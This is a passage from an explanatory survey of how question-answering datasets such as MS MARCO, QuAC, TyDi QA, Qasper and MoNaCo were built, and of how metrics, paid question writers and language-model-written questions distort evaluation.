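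He and colleagues point out that "You can do it" and "You can't do it" count as close agreement under these scores. Three of the four words match in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.75. A correct answer can score much lower. For the MS MARCO query "tablespoon in cup", one editor answered "16" and another rewrote it as "There are 16 tablespoons in a cup." Scored against the longer version alone, "16" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.25 if the two are weighted equally. The wrong answer "There are 12 tablespoons in a cup" would get 0.86.

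He et al. reduced the problem for yes/no questions by labeling each answer "yes", "no" or "depends" and comparing a system's answer only with references that have the same label. The labels don't help when an answer gives the wrong number of tablespoons.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues criticised both datasets for these scoring difficulties. They also objected that Bajaj and colleagues, who built MS MARCO, hadn't discussed how much acceptable answers vary or measured the quality of their annotations, which Kwiatkowski's team had found to be critical. The objection about variation is a little harsh, because Bajaj and colleagues do score some answers against several editors' versions to allow for different phrasing. But they don't report how often the editors agreed.

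Kwiatkowski and colleagues add that systems already score higher than people on DuReader, as measured by BLEU. When He and colleagues released the dataset, people scored 56.1 and the best baseline scored 31.9, so later systems must have overtaken people. This is weak evidence that those systems read better than people, because a BLEU score barely changes when "can" is replaced with "can't".

MS MARCO's human scores aren't much more reliable. Systems passed the first score in about 15 months. To replace it, Bajaj and colleagues had five of the best editors answer each of 1,427 questions, then kept whichever answer was closest to the reference. No editor could make that choice without seeing the reference, so the new human score is too high.

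### Hiding the text from paid question writers

Researchers without a search log can pay people to ask about a text they haven't read. *NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did this with CNN articles, *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) with Wikipedia articles about people, and TyDi QA (Clark and colleagues) with Wikipedia articles in 11 languages. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) introduced Qasper, whose questions are about natural language processing papers.

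| Dataset | What the asker saw | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | An article's headline and summary points | Other workers, from the article | 119,633 |
| QuAC | A section's title and the article's first paragraph | A partner who could read the section | 98,407 |
| TyDi QA | The first 100 characters of an article | Annotators, from a page that Google found | About 204,000 |
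| Qasper | A paper's title and abstract | Other specialists, from the whole paper | 5,049 |

Clark and colleagues group NewsQA with SQuAD as a test of knowledge the asker already has, but NewsQA's question writers saw summary points, not the article. Trischler and colleagues also rejected questions that shared too many words with those points. They labeled 1,000 questions from each dataset by hand and found that word matching was still enough to answer 32.7% of NewsQA's questions and 39.8% of SQuAD's. NewsQA had more questions that required inference or combining sentences (33.9%, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD). The difference in word matching is small, perhaps because a summary already supplies the names and main events. Writing from a summary also produces some questions that make sense only with the article, such as "When were the findings published?"

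In QuAC, a "student" asks a "teacher" about a section of text that the student cannot see. The teacher replies with a span from the section and indicates whether the student should keep asking about that subject. In one conversation, the student learns that Daffy Duck's lisp was barely noticeable in the early cartoons and asks why it was added. The teacher gives the "official" story, and the student asks whether there is an unofficial one. These questions follow from the teacher's answers, so they would be very hard to write in advance, and they seem to come from real curiosity.

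But the payments also shaped the questions. Choi and colleagues paid for each completed turn, at a rate that rose as the conversation went on, and a conversation ended after a third unanswerable question. Students therefore had a reason to ask questions the teacher could answer. In a sample of 100 questions, 11% were versions of "anything else?", such as "What else did he research?"

A model that came within 6 F1 points of people on SQuAD was 20 points behind them on QuAC. Hiding the text from the questioners can't fully explain the larger gap, because 86% of the sampled questions made sense only with the conversation or the article's subject in mind. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that, unlike searches, the conversations tend to move through the text from beginning to end.

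TyDi QA's workers had more freedom. Clark and colleagues told them to ask anything they wanted to know that the snippet didn't answer, even if the question was only loosely related to it. Given "Apple is a fruit", a worker might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched for each question on Google and took the top Wikipedia page in the question's language, which often didn't contain the answer. People wrote the questions in their own languages because translations tend to keep the original's word order and subject matter. A Bengali speaker asked about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that an English dataset would be unlikely to mention.

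Clark and colleagues argued in 2020 that hiding the answer from the question writer produces harder questions, citing the fact that systems had mostly solved SQuAD but not Natural Questions or QuAC. Whether Natural Questions was still unsolved depends on which human score is used for comparison. A system had already outscored a single annotator in 2019, and only the 20-person super-annotator still scored higher.

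Dasigi and colleagues came closest to recruiting people who might need the answers. Their 25 question writers were graduate students and freelancers who regularly read papers in the field. They could search for papers that interested them, and they earned about $25 an hour however many questions they wrote. The resulting dataset, Qasper, is small, with about a twentieth as many questions as QuAC, all from one field.

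Qasper's answers were also harder to find and agree on than SQuAD's. Among answerable questions with evidence only in the text, more than half needed evidence from several paragraphs. When Dasigi and colleagues compared people's answers with one another, people scored 60.9 F1, and the best system of 2021 scored 27 points lower. That system was much weaker than today's, so the gap mainly shows how different Qasper was from SQuAD at the time.

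### Does prompted curiosity count as an information need?

Hiding the text makes it likely that the asker doesn't know the answer. Whether a paid worker wants to know it is less clear.

Clark and colleagues argue that asking questions in response to prompts resembles the way questions arise in life. A person sees a dog in the street or a scene in a film, becomes curious and asks a question. On this view, the snippet about apples makes people curious just as the dog does. Many real searches probably come from idle curiosity too, and nobody would exclude them for that reason.

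The argument's weakness is that workers had to ask something because it was their job. They also lose nothing if the answer is useless, whereas someone who asks whether to have a wisdom tooth removed, as in one of DuReader's questions, may act on the answer. Even the people who wrote Qasper's questions were seeing 94% of the abstracts for the first time, so few can have had a question in mind beforehand.

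Prompting hardly matters for studying how people phrase questions. TyDi QA's questions have little overlap with their answers, which suggests that a short prompt that doesn't reveal the answer removes most of the borrowed wording. But prompted questions are a poor substitute for spontaneous ones when studying what people ask about. Clark and colleagues discouraged opinion questions, which made up a third of those in Baidu's log, and Choi and colleagues' choice of articles favored entertainers. A high score on such a dataset is therefore better evidence that a system handles unfamiliar wording than that it would satisfy its users.

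### Questions that need dozens of pages

People seldom ask search engines very demanding questions, so for MoNaCo, Wolfson and colleagues asked 24 crowdworkers to write questions that a given persona, such as a theatre scholar, might have. They also gave the workers five sample questions that would take a long time to answer. The team wrote the first samples and later replaced them with workers' own questions.

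One of the resulting questions is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. Answering it takes 719 Wikipedia pages. The median question takes 12 pages. The average is 43 because a few questions take far more.

No worker could be expected to answer such a question in one sitting, so four experienced workers split each one into steps. Other workers answered the resulting simple questions, and a program combined their answers. The 1,851 original questions cost about $1,700, at $0.90 each. At the stated rates, answering each of the 90,773 simple questions even once would have cost roughly $20,000. After checking, 1,315 of the original questions remained.

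Wolfson and colleagues tested 15 language models. The best, OpenAI's o3, had an F1 of 61.2 when answering from memory. GPT-4o scored about 59 even with all the evidence provided, so finding the pages wasn't the only difficulty. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

MoNaCo's procedure is further from real users than TyDi QA's, because its workers had to guess what someone else, such as a theatre scholar, would want to know, while TyDi QA's workers could ask about things they wanted to know themselves. MoNaCo's workers may also have imitated the form of the sample questions. The advantage is that MoNaCo tests requests that people might make of a capable assistant but would never have typed into a search engine.

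### Questions written by language models

Many organisations now run chatbots that search a set of documents and use a language model to answer from what they find. Developers want to test these systems before anyone uses them, so they often have a language model write questions from the documents, just as crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions from passages.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared model-written questions with students' own while testing a chatbot for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's NotebookLM wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. A typical model-written question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote things like "Session end date?" The students' questions averaged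 6.8 words and the model's averaged 15.7.

The table shows how often the right page was among the top five results. It covers all the model's questions but only the 165 student questions that a single page could answer.

| Search method | Model-written questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned retriever, first database | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Learned retriever, second database | 84.9% | 54.5% |
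| Second database with BM25 added | 89.6% | 52.7% |
| Always the same five popular pages | 23.3% | 54.5% |

Adding BM25 helped with the model's questions but not with the students', which resembles the difference between SQuAD and Natural Questions. Kucia and Gawlik conclude that a developer relying on the model's questions would choose the wrong system. The two versions of the second database differ by only three student questions, so neither is clearly more accurate, but BM25 increased the time per search from 1.6 to 2.7 seconds.

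The last row shows that a fixed list of five pages did as well on students' questions as the best search method, because students kept asking about the same few things. A quarter of their answerable questions needed the academic calendar, but none of the model-written questions fell into the study's academic calendar category. No single page answered another 157 student questions (49%), often because they needed live or personal information. Every model-written question had an answer by design, as in the original SQuAD.

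The student questions came from a survey, and Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that tired respondents may have written less than they would to a chatbot. They also used NotebookLM's default settings, so a more careful prompt might have produced shorter questions. They recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch, which is enough to reveal a 30-point gap but not to choose between two similar systems.

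Model-written questions can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making retrieval look harder than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a working system whose real queries averaged seven words and were typically keyword phrases that BM25 could match directly to the right article. The synthetic queries were 10 to 20 words long and used a broader vocabulary, so they overlapped less with the articles. They suggested that more than 90% of queries needed a language model's help to find the right text, but under the system's own rules, only 27.8% of real queries did.

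In SQuAD, wording borrowed from the passages made word matching look better than it was for real users, while here unfamiliar wording made it look worse. In both cases, the test questions misrepresented how users write, and a developer couldn't have known the direction of the error without some real queries.

Hiding the documents from the model doesn't fully solve the problem, because its training data may cover the subject. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models short descriptions of a person's situation and asked for the search queries that person might type. One description was of a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but one model's query included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms the friend would probably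 learn only from the search results.

To find such terms automatically, Ma and colleagues looked for terms that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the description and from every query crowdworkers had written for it. These made up 6.8% of the meaningful terms in the models' queries when the models saw only the description, and 10.2% when they also saw key terms from the documents. Telling models to avoid unsupported terms helped, but a fifth of the queries still contained at least one.

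These figures are probably too high, because people who checked a sample judged that only 45.5% of the flagged terms would have required research. The human rate is zero by definition, so the study can't show how much more often models use such terms than people do. The terms also explained less than 2% of the variation in overall search scores. Still, a language model often has vocabulary from the page that a person who hasn't read it would usually lack.

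### Questions from chatbot logs

Researchers can now also collect what people ask chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude made public through shared links. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025 and contain 660,293 turns, an average of 4.6 each. The users wrote for their own purposes, so the collection avoids SQuAD's problem of paid workers copying from the passage they were asking about. But people choose which conversations to share, and they probably leave out many that are private, dull or unsuccessful.

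*Search Arena* (2025) collected people's prompts to language models that can search the web, together with their preferences between the replies. People asked the model to check a fact in only about a fifth of the prompts. In most, they wanted something like an analysis, a recommendation or help with a problem. Many prompts were ambiguous or required current information.

Neither SQuAD nor Natural Questions covers most of these requests, and nobody can mark a span of text as the correct laptop recommendation. Judging replies by people's preferences avoids the need for a reference answer, but someone who asked because they didn't know the answer may prefer a wrong reply.
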